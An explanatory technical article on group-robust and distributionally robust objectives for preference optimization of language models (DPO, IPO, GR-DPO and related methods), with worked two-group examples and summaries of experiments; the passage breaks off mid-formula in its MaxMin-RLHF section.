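# Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives in preference optimization

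## How preference optimization averages over comparisons

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which annotators choose between pairs of responses and the model learns to favour the kind they chose. Developers use comparisons because people recognize a good answer far more easily than they can specify one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The usual training objective is an average over all the recorded choices, so a model can do well on it and still serve some annotators badly if they supply few of those choices or disagree with most of the others.

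Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives replace the average loss with a worst case, which is either the loss of the worst-off group or the loss under an unfavourable reweighting of the data. Some other objectives also called "robust" do nearly the opposite: they reduce the influence of the comparisons that fit worst, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. All of these objectives modify the same ordinary loss.

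### From a comparison to a loss

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The label is the same whether the annotator found the other response slightly worse or intolerable.

Learning from such labels takes some assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a numerical score, its reward $r$, and lets the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

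$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%.

The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model (the policy, $\pi$) to earn high reward without straying too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

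$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The maximization above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as a multiple of beta:

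$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the margin, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

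$$m = \beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) assigns each comparison a loss of $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and minimizes the mean loss over the dataset. The implied preference probability, $\sigma(m)$, is the model's estimate of how likely an annotator was to choose the response that the label favours. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat DPO as ordinary yes-or-no prediction, with a prompt and two responses as input. They caution that a positive margin means only that training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. The rejected response may still be more likely, and both responses may have become less likely.

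### Two groups and one margin

Suppose one prompt has two responses, A and B. Group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers A 90% of the time. Group 2 supplies the other 20% and prefers B 90% of the time. The prompt doesn't indicate which group is asking, so the model applies the same margin for A over B to both groups.

A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pooled comparisons. The logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, a standard result that Wills and colleagues restate for DPO. The best margin here is therefore log(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. At that margin, the loss is −log 0.74, or 0.301, on a comparison that A won and −log 0.26, or 1.347, on one that B won. Each group's loss in the table is the average of these two values, weighted by how often the group picks each response.

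| | Share of comparisons | Prefers A | Loss before training | Loss after DPO | Lowest loss if fitted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 90% | 0.693 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.693 | 1.242 | 0.325 |
| Pooled | 100% | 74% | 0.693 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for both groups. Training lowers the average loss to 0.573 but raises group 2's loss by about 80%, leaving that group worse off than under the reference policy. A developer who watched only the average would call the run a success. Average accuracy also obscures the difference between the groups, because a model that favours A agrees with 74% of the labels overall, but with 90% of group 1's and only 10% of group 2's.

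*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference probability as an average over people, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A. By that definition 74% is exactly right, and DPO has made no statistical mistake. But as Halpern and colleagues put it, the standard approach interprets conflicting labels as noisy readings of one shared truth, when they may come from people who want different things.

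DPO's gradient weights each comparison by one minus its implied preference probability, so comparisons that the model fits badly already have more influence. If 74 of 100 comparisons favour A and 26 favour B, the two sides balance when the model's implied probability of preferring A is 0.74. The 74 comparisons then have weight 0.26 each and the 26 have weight 0.74 each, so both sides total 19.24. The loss treats all 26 labels for B identically, although 18 come from group 2 and 8 come from members of group 1, who may have meant their choice or may have clicked the wrong button.

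### Beta and the squared-loss variant

Beta determines how far the policy must move to reach the margin, but it does not change any loss in the table. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often. With beta at 1, the trained model favours A by 2.8 to 1, which matches the annotators' split. With beta at 0.1, the same margin requires a ratio of about 35,000 to 1, so a 74% majority for A produces a model that almost never answers B. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that seemingly minor aggregation errors in the learned rewards can become large once a policy is optimized against them.

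Unanimous labels make matters worse. If A wins every recorded comparison, the log-odds are infinite, and no value of beta keeps the policy near its reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can easily happen by chance. When the true preference is 80%, three comparisons all go the same way as the majority about half the time. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor, the loss on each comparison is

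$$\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

so unanimous labels take the margin to one half and no further. On the two-group example the IPO margin is 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. At a beta of 0.1 that favours A by 11 to 1, where DPO gave 35,000 to 1.

IPO still minimizes an average loss, however, so the majority determines which direction the policy moves, even though the bounded margin limits how far it moves. Training raises group 2's squared loss from 0.25 to 0.50 while lowering the average from 0.25 to 0.19.

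### What one set of rewards leaves out

When people with differing preferences compare only two responses, a single reward fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks the majority's choice higher. For more than two, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count tends to favour compromise answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

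Averaging over comparisons mostly discards how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a case in which 90% of people slightly prefer response A to response B (rewards of 1 and 0.5), while the other 10% find A offensive (rewards of −10 and 0.5). A still wins about 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it, even though B has the higher average reward across people. Average reward is a debatable measure, but it cannot in general be recovered from comparisons pooled without a record of who made them.

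Pooled preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model even when each group follows it. Suppose the example includes a response C, and group 1 prefers B to C 90% of the time while group 2 prefers C to B 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, group 1 then prefers A to C about 99% of the time and group 2 about 1%. In the pooled data, A beats B 74% of the time, B beats C 74%, and A beats C 79%. Rewards that matched both 74% figures would predict 89% for A over C, so no single set of rewards fits all three numbers. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not remove this kind of error.

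Even so, the example may make real training look better than it is, because it assumes that the model at least learns the 74%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models assign much the same reward gaps to pairs of responses that divided the annotators as to pairs on which they agreed, even when training used every annotator's label. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before training, which in the example would turn 74% into 100% and remove group 2's preferences from the data.

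### Three reasons a group can do badly

Group 2's loss is high because it disagrees with the majority. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would leave it at 1.242. Giving both groups equal weight would help only partly. The pooled preference would be 50%, the margin would be zero, and both groups would have a loss of 0.693, more than twice what each could have alone. The groups conflict because the model must use one margin for both. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by including the group's identity in the prompt. The model could then learn a margin of +2.2 for group 1 and −2.2 for group 2, which would lower both losses to 0.325.

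Too little data also hurts a group by making its preferences hard to estimate. Suppose the prompt does name group 2, which prefers B 90% of the time, but the group has supplied only five comparisons. All five will favour B with probability 59%. If they do, DPO drives the margin towards certainty, and the training loss becomes very low while the loss on new comparisons does not. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap in image classifiers trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds against a land background. The standard model fitted every group perfectly in training and scored 97.3% on test images overall, but 60.0% on its worst group. The rare photographs also had misleading backgrounds, so scarcity was not the only cause.

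A group's preferences can also be hard to learn even when the group has plenty of data and agrees with the others. If its annotators choose B only 60% of the time, the loss is at least 0.673 even for a model fitted to them alone, barely below the 0.693 of a coin toss. In other cases, the starting model is weak on the group. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Two of the five groups already had the lowest accuracy before preference training, which the paper attributes to the base model. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, those two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five.

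These causes need different remedies. More labels help a group that has too few, but not one that the majority outvotes. Weighting comparisons by inverse group size corrects for unequal numbers, but has no effect when groups are the same size, as Ramesh and colleagues note of their equal-group simulations. We cannot tell from a high group loss alone which cause is responsible.

### The general form of a worst-case objective

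DPO and IPO both take the mix of comparisons in the dataset as given. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does not. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In the general form,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

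where $\theta$ is the model, $z$ a data point (here, a comparison) and $\ell$ its loss. An imagined adversary picks the distribution $Q$ that makes the expected loss largest, and training looks for the model that does best against that choice. The adversary may choose only from the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$. If the set contains nothing but the observed distribution, the objective is the ordinary average again.

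A common choice of set contains every distribution within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the observed data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts the DPO loss into this form to prepare for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. In the two-group example, an adversary who can reweight comparisons would shift weight towards the labels for B, regardless of who gave them.

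Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum reverses the effect, because training then uses the most favourable distribution in the set and gives less weight to data the model fits badly. The word "robust" has been used for both approaches. Kuhn and colleagues note that the optimistic version, which uses the minimum, recovers many estimators from robust statistics, the field concerned with outliers and contaminated data.

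Sagawa and colleagues build the ambiguity set from known groups because a broad set can make training optimize for distributions that no real population would produce. The adversary may mix the groups in any proportions but may not alter the data within each one. No mixture has a higher loss than the worst single group, so the inner maximum is the largest of the groups' average losses, which for the DPO model in the example is group 2's 1.242.

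## Minimizing the loss of the worst-off group

Ramesh and colleagues took group DRO, the known-groups method that Sagawa and colleagues used on image classifiers, and applied it to preference optimization. Let $L_g(\pi)$ be the average DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on $D_g$, the comparisons from group $g$. Group-robust DPO (GR-DPO) looks for the policy whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

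$$\min_\pi \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\pi), \qquad L_g(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_g}\,[\log \sigma(m)]$$

By this measure, ordinary DPO made the model in the two-group example worse, because it raised the worst-group loss from 0.693 to 1.242.

A maximum is awkward to train on directly, because only one group at a time affects it. An equivalent form gives every group a weight $\alpha_g$, with weights that are never negative and sum to one:

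$$\min_\pi \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g \, L_g(\pi)$$

The two forms agree because no mixture of groups can have a higher loss than the worst one. The second form describes a game in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and an adversary chooses the weights to raise it. Fixing the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 would give ordinary DPO on the example, and fixing them at 0.5 and 0.5 would give weighting by inverse group size. GR-DPO instead adjusts the weights as the policy's loss on each group changes.

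Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the groups could also be topics or tasks, such as mathematics and physics questions, instead of populations of people. These groups would share no prompts, and the preferences in one might not conflict with those in another.

The paper calls the general method Group Robust Preference Optimization, or GRPO, but most people who use that abbreviation mean Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used to train reasoning models. That algorithm samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean, so it has no worst-off group to protect. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) train with Group Relative Policy Optimization while using group DRO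 to shift weight towards harder sets of prompts, and they add a remark to distinguish the two meanings of "group". The survey *RLHF* (2025) avoids the clash by using the name GR-DPO.

### One training step

The algorithm alternates between the two players. Suppose the dataset has $N$ comparisons, of which $N_g$ come from group $g$, and let $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the loss on one comparison. Each step has four parts:

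1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, then draw one comparison from it. This amounts to drawing a comparison at random from the whole dataset.
2. Multiply the drawn group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \, \ell \, N/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. Leave the other weights alone.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the model's parameters against the gradient of $\ell$, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$ and a learning rate. If the parameters leave the permitted range, bring them back to the nearest point inside it.

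The loss is never negative, so the second part can only raise the weight of the group it touches. Renormalization then lowers the weights of the other groups. The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign in $\ell$, and implementing it as written would take weight away from the groups the model fits worst.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. In the example, group 2 supplies one in five draws, each counted 5 times, and group 1 supplies four in five, each counted 1.25 times. Over many draws, a group's weight depends on its average loss rather than the number of comparisons it supplied. The same factor in the fourth part stops the larger group from dominating the gradient.

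A single update on the example shows the direction of movement. The update starts from the policy DPO produced, with equal weights and a step size of 0.5, the value Ramesh and colleagues used for GR-DPO in their simulations. It uses each group's full average loss instead of one random draw to avoid sampling noise.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss under the DPO policy | 0.406 | 1.242 |
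| Multiplier, exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.225 | 1.861 |
| Weight before renormalizing | 0.613 | 0.930 |
| New weight | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The new weights change the policy. For a group that prefers A with probability $p$, the slope of its loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - p$. At the DPO solution, where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.74, the slope is −0.16 for group 1 and +0.64 for group 2. With DPO's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, these slopes cancel, so DPO stops there. With weights of 0.40 and 0.60, the weighted sum is about +0.32, so the gradient step lowers the margin and moves the policy away from A.

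If training then held the new weights fixed until the margin settled, it would overshoot. The reweighted preference for A would be 42%, the model would lean slightly towards B, and the losses would be about 0.84 for group 1 and 0.57 for group 2. Group 1 would be worse off, so the next updates would return some weight to it. The process balances at equal weights and a margin of zero.

Training on single draws is much noisier. A group 2 comparison that B won has a loss of 1.347 and counts five times. At a step size of 0.5, one such draw would multiply the group's weight by 29, taking it from 0.50 to 0.97 after normalization. How quickly the weights move therefore depends heavily on the step size and on the size of the smallest group.

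### What the theory guarantees

A Nash equilibrium of the game is a policy and a set of weights such that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. In the example, a margin of zero and equal weights form an equilibrium. Both groups have a loss of 0.693 at that margin, so the adversary gains nothing by moving weight between them. With equal weights, the reweighted preference is 50%, so no other margin gives a lower weighted loss.

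Ramesh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for log-linear policies. In such a policy, the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum. A language model fits this description if developers train only its final layer. The proof also assumes a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. Under these conditions, the DPO loss is convex in the parameters (any local minimum is a global minimum) and the objective is linear in the group weights, so a classical minimax theorem applies.

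They also prove that after $T$ steps, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters is within $O(T^{-1/2})$ of the lowest achievable, so halving the bound on this gap takes four times as many steps. The result assumes that the loss is convex, non-negative and bounded, with a limited slope, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. The number of steps needed for a given guarantee also grows in proportion to $N/\min_g N_g$, so a dataset whose smallest group supplies 1% of the comparisons needs 20 times as many steps as one whose smallest group supplies 20%.

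Drawing groups with equal probability removes the size corrections from the algorithm and replaces $N/\min_g N_g$ in the bound with the number of groups, which is never larger. The paper presents the size-proportional version instead, citing its greater numerical stability.

These guarantees do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, because changing the inner layers of a neural network makes the loss non-convex. The convergence result also applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas the algorithm as written returns the parameters from the last step. For a full language model, the theory is a reason to try the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

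### The squared-loss version

Group-robust IPO (GR-IPO) applies the same construction to IPO by minimizing the largest of the groups' average squared losses. In the two-group example, its minimum is also at a margin of zero, where both groups have a squared loss of 0.25, compared with 0.50 for group 2 under ordinary IPO.

The squared loss has a computational advantage for log-linear policies. Once the group weights are fixed, finding the best parameters is a weighted linear regression, which has an exact solution:

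$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ holds the features of a preferred response minus those of the rejected one, $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the comparison weights $\alpha_g/N_g$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Training can then alternate between updating the group weights from the full group losses and solving the regression, without a learning rate for the policy, although full language models still need gradient steps.

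### Naming the group in the prompt

The example so far has hidden the group from the model. When two groups prefer A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and share one margin, the difference between their losses has a simple form:

$$L_2 - L_1 = (p_1 - p_2)\, m$$

If group 1 leans towards A and group 2 towards B, any positive margin gives group 2 the higher loss and any negative margin gives group 1 the higher loss. A margin of zero minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, regardless of the groups' sizes or the strength of their preferences. On this single prompt, the best margin would be zero even if group 2 had only 1% of the comparisons and preferred B by 51 to 49, while group 1 had the other 99% and preferred A by 99 to 1. The effect is weaker on a dataset with many prompts, because the objective compares each group's average loss over all its comparisons, and a group with low loss on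 other prompts has less weight on this one.

A margin of zero means that training leaves the relative probabilities of A and B where the reference policy had them. If the reference policy favoured A by 10 to 1, the model at GR-DPO's zero-margin solution still favours A by 10 to 1, rather than producing A and B equally often.

Ramesh and colleagues name the group in every prompt, which removes the deadlock because the model can then learn a separate margin for each group.

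| | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, group not named | 0.406 | 1.242 |
| GR-DPO, group not named | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| DPO, group named | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| GR-DPO, group named | 0.325 | 0.325 |

DPO and GR-DPO reach the same solution if the prompt names the group, the model is flexible enough, and there is enough data. Naming the group resolves the disagreement between groups, so the worst-case objective adds nothing.

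One of the paper's own results follows the same logic. Suppose that developers already have a reward function for every combination of question and group, and train a policy to maximize the worst group's reward, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy is exactly the one that ordinary training would give. An unrestricted policy can choose its responses separately for each prompt, and the same question with two different group names counts as two prompts. The policy that is best for each group is therefore available all at once, and no group has to give anything up. Worst-case weighting can only matter at the stage where training fits the comparisons, which is where GR-DPO puts it. (MaxMin-RLHF, a related method, fits a separate reward model to each group and then trains a policy for the one with the lowest reward.)

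In practice, models have limited flexibility and data are finite. All groups share the same parameters, so a gradient step on one country's questions also changes the answers for another. Training ends after a limited number of steps, and the group weights determine which group's errors it corrects first. Scarce data are harder to deal with, because extra weight on five comparisons makes the model fit those five more closely without helping it predict a sixth. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularization for this reason.

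Naming the group in the prompt also makes deployment harder, because someone has to know which group each user belongs to, and a prompt that names no group is unlike those in training. GR-DPO without group names in the prompt needs group labels only during training, but the model then has to give every group the same answer, even when their preferences conflict.

### Simulations with two groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested both objectives on a small artificial problem. A prompt is a point in a square, a response is one of eight actions, and a formula determines each action's reward. The action with the higher reward always wins the comparison, so the data contain no wrong labels. Each run used 300 comparisons, and the reported results are averages over 20 random seeds.

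The two groups in the main set-up have the same preferences, since the formulas give them identical rewards for every action. The policy uses the same four parameters for both groups, but the features that those parameters multiply are in swapped order for the second group, so parameters that suit one group misfit the other. The set-up therefore tests parameter sharing, which is the case where a worst-case objective should help even though the features reveal the group.

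The baselines were ordinary DPO and IPO, and versions of each that weight comparisons by inverse group size, a method the paper calls importance sampling. The groups were unequal in a different way in each of three scenarios. In the scenarios with unequal difficulty, one group compared each action with the one farthest from it, which made the winner easy to learn, while the other group compared neighbouring actions.

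| Group sizes | Difficulty | Worst-group loss of GR-DPO and GR-IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Equal | Slightly lower than with inverse-size weighting |
| Equal | Unequal | Lower than ordinary training; inverse-size weighting changes nothing |
| 80% and 20% | Unequal | Clearly lower than both baselines |

Inverse-size weighting corrects only for differences in group size, while GR-DPO gives more weight to groups with higher loss, whatever the cause. When groups are equal in size and difficulty, there is no imbalance for either method to correct, and Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage over standard training. They also expect some loss of average performance when GR-DPO does help, and offer a variant that combines the average and worst-case objectives.

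The main text describes the robust methods as consistently better, but the appendix contains exceptions. In a second set-up, the groups have different rewards but the same features, so the policy cannot tell them apart. When difficulty was unequal, GR-DPO still had the lowest worst-group loss and the lowest reward error, which is how much true reward the worst group loses when the policy's most probable action is chosen instead of the best one. GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but a higher reward error. The paper calls this overfitting. However, overfitting would normally raise the validation loss, and GR-IPO's was lower, so the result may simply mean that a group's loss can improve while the choices made for it get worse. With unequal sizes and equal difficulty, GR-IPO did no better than inverse-size weighting.

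### Survey answers from five countries

The paper's only language model experiment used GR-IPO, so it did not test GR-DPO directly. Ramesh and colleagues used data from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions that records what share of respondents in each country chose each option. Using answers from five countries, they first trained Gemma-2B to produce each country's most popular answer, then used IPO or GR-IPO to train it on comparisons between that answer and another option chosen at random. With both methods, every prompt named the country.

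Because of the country names, no country could outvote another. The data also contain no disagreement within countries, because each comparison uses a country's most popular answer as the winner. If 45% of Nigerians chose one option but more chose another, the first can appear only as a rejected response. The paper describes the goal as matching each country's full distribution of answers, but these labels don't include that distribution. The experiment can still test whether reweighting helps groups on which the model starts out weak.

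GR-IPO apparently helps the worst-off group. Over five seeds, it gave a lower worst-group test loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. Accuracy here is the share of test comparisons that the learned preferences order correctly.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish because the paper and its appendix show the results only as charts. The axis for worst-group accuracy has marks at 70% and 75%, so the difference is probably several percentage points rather than tens. The axis for worst-group loss has marks from 1,600 to 2,000, and the paper's version of the squared loss starts at $(1/2\beta)^2$, or 2,500 with beta at 0.01. This suggests that both methods left the worst-off country with well over half of its initial loss.

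The countries that GR-IPO favoured were not the smallest.

| Country | Questions | Group number, if numbered in the listed order | Change in weight under GR-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 1 | Down |
| Egypt | 570 | 2 | Up |
| India | 376 | 3 | Down |
| China | 309 | 4 | Down |
| Japan | 712 | 5 | Up |

If that numbering is right, which the paper never confirms, inverse-size weighting would have raised China's weight the most and lowered Japan's, whereas GR-IPO did the opposite. Ramesh and colleagues did not run inverse-size weighting on the survey data, so the simulations are the only direct comparison of the two methods.

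The experiment's results call for caution. The test set was 10% of the data, or about 57 questions for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so a single question changes either country's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The two methods also differed in more than their objective. After separate tuning, GR-IPO used twice the learning rate of IPO. It cut that rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, while IPO cut its rate when the average validation loss stopped improving. Some of GR-IPO's benefit may come from that schedule.

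The weights moved slowly. With the paper's step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a loss of about 2,000, one Japanese comparison raises Japan's weight by roughly 0.4% before renormalization. Slow updates keep training stable but are a disadvantage if the worst-off group changes.

### When the worst-off group changes during training

In GR-DPO, a group's weight depends on all the loss the group has accumulated since training began, because each update multiplies the previous weight by an exponential in the group's loss. Suppose one group's loss exceeds another's by 0.3 for 100 steps, and then the order reverses with the same gap. The first group will keep the larger weight for another 100 steps, although it is no longer the worse off.

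Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, measured how often such reversals happen. They trained models on several data sources and recorded which source had the highest smoothed loss. During DPO, the worst source changed an average of 31 times per 1,000 steps, with a range of 13 to 53 across experiments. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 41 changes and reinforcement learning 20. Some of these changes may not matter, because a method that succeeds in equalizing the losses leaves the sources nearly tied, and small fluctuations can then change which one is worst.

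Zang and colleagues' theory takes the largest loss of any source at each step and adds these up over training, $\sum_t \max_k L_k(\theta_t)$, where $L_k(\theta_t)$ is the loss of source $k$ with the parameters at step $t$. The usual analysis of group DRO adds up each source's loss over training and takes the largest total, $\max_k \sum_t L_k(\theta_t)$. If two sources alternate between losses of 0 and 1 for 1,000 steps, so that one of them always has a loss of 1, the per-step measure gives 1,000 and the usual measure gives 500. An algorithm can therefore do well on the usual measure while some source is always doing badly.

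Their algorithm, DUCB-OGD, adjusts how often it samples each source and leaves the gradient unweighted. For each source, it keeps a moving average of losses that gives older losses less weight. It adds a bonus that grows the longer the source goes unsampled, because an old estimate is a poor guide to the current model's loss. The next batch comes from the source with the highest sum of average loss and bonus. The version used in the experiments adds randomness so that one batch can mix several sources.

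For convex losses, the average gap to the best worst-case loss shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. A faster rate of $T^{-1/2}$ is possible under the older measure, but that measure is easier to satisfy. Zang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than logarithmic factors if its only feedback is the loss of the batch it has just drawn.

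The DPO experiments trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on the code, multilingual and STEM portions of HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They included both variants of AutoMixAlign, a method that first trains a specialist model on each source and then favours the sources where the general model falls furthest behind its specialist. The figures are percentage accuracies on held-out comparisons.

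| Sampling method | Qwen2.5-3B, worst source | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Llama3.2-3B, worst source | Llama3.2-3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 76.76 | 80.53 | 73.79 | 81.06 |
| AutoMixAlign (AMA-R) | 78.19 | 79.45 | 74.22 | 78.00 |
| AutoMixAlign (AMA-S) | 80.25 | 82.35 | 77.37 | 80.48 |
| DUCB-OGD | 79.33 | 81.59 | 77.42 | 81.88 |

Compared with uniform sampling, DUCB-OGD raised accuracy on the worst source by 2.6 points on Qwen and 3.6 on Llama, and average accuracy also rose slightly. Over three Qwen runs, the gain on the worst source was 2.57 ± 1.04 points. Training was barely slower, at 21.94 seconds per step compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling. AMA-S did better than DUCB-OGD on Qwen and about as well on Llama, but it needed three specialist models first.

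The sources in this experiment are kinds of task, so the gains apply to material that is hard to learn rather than to disagreement among annotators. The DPO runs also don't test GR-DPO itself, because AutoMixAlign bases its cumulative weights on each source's gap to its specialist rather than on the source's plain loss. The evidence that long memory is harmful comes from a reinforcement learning run on two reasoning tasks, where the cumulative method kept favouring one task well after the other had become the worse. Whether faster tracking would improve on GR-DPO for groups of annotators remains untested.

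## Loss, reward and regret as measures of who is worst off

GR-DPO treats the group with the highest loss as the worst off. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a group's choices, which is only loosely related to how well the model's responses suit that group. Other methods rank groups by the expected reward of the responses they receive, or by regret, which is how far that reward falls short of the best the group could have had. The worst-off group can differ between these measures on the same data, and the resulting policies then differ too.

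### The part of a loss that training cannot remove

If a group's annotators split 55/45 between two responses, no model can bring the group's average loss below 0.688. For a group that splits 90/10, the minimum is 0.325. Suppose the prompt names the group and the model has fitted both groups perfectly. The worst-group loss is then 0.688, and GR-DPO keeps moving weight to the 55/45 group, although nothing can lower its loss. With a step size of 0.5 and updates based on each group's full loss, that group's weight would grow to about 9,000 times the other's within 50 steps. The 90/10 group's loss could also rise from 0.325 to almost 0.688 without changing the worst-group loss, which would undo nearly all of the group's improvement from training.

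The floor also matters when the groups share a margin. Suppose the two groups are the same size, both lean towards A, and the prompt doesn't indicate who is asking.

| Objective | Margin | Implied preference for A | Loss, 55/45 group | Loss, 90/10 group | Excess over floor, 55/45 group | Excess over floor, 90/10 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.97 | 72.5% | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
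| Worst-group loss | 0.20 | 55% | 0.688 | 0.618 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Largest excess loss | 1.04 | 74% | 0.770 | 0.407 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

Minimizing the worst-group loss fits the undecided group exactly and gives the decided group only about a fifth of the improvement it could have had. Subtracting each group's floor from its loss and minimizing the largest excess spreads the shortfall evenly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the general point that under GR-DPO, a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from its own best.

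The floor also changes the outcome of some conflicts. If one group prefers A by 99 to 1 and another prefers B by 51 to 49, minimizing the largest excess loss gives a margin of 1.27, an implied preference of 78% for A, because the second group has only a weak preference for B. GR-DPO gives a margin of zero. When the groups disagree with equal strength, as in the 90/10 and 10/90 example, their floors are equal and both objectives give a margin of zero.

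Developers have to estimate the floor, usually by training a specialist model on each group, as AutoMixAlign does for data sources. If a group has only a few comparisons, the specialist's training loss would underestimate the floor and so overstate the group's shortfall.

The floor also depends on how the groups are defined. A 55/45 split may come from people who hardly care, or from one camp that always chooses A and another that always chooses B. Separating the camps would lower both floors to zero and reveal a conflict that looks like unavoidable noise when they are grouped together.

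### The group with the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measure a group's position by the reward that it would assign to the model's responses. They begin with a result about what happens when developers fit one reward to everyone. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the reward fitted to the pooled comparisons, $\phi_u$ those of the reward that fits group $u$, and $\eta_u$ that group's share of the data. For rewards that are linear in a set of features, and with unlimited data,

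$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

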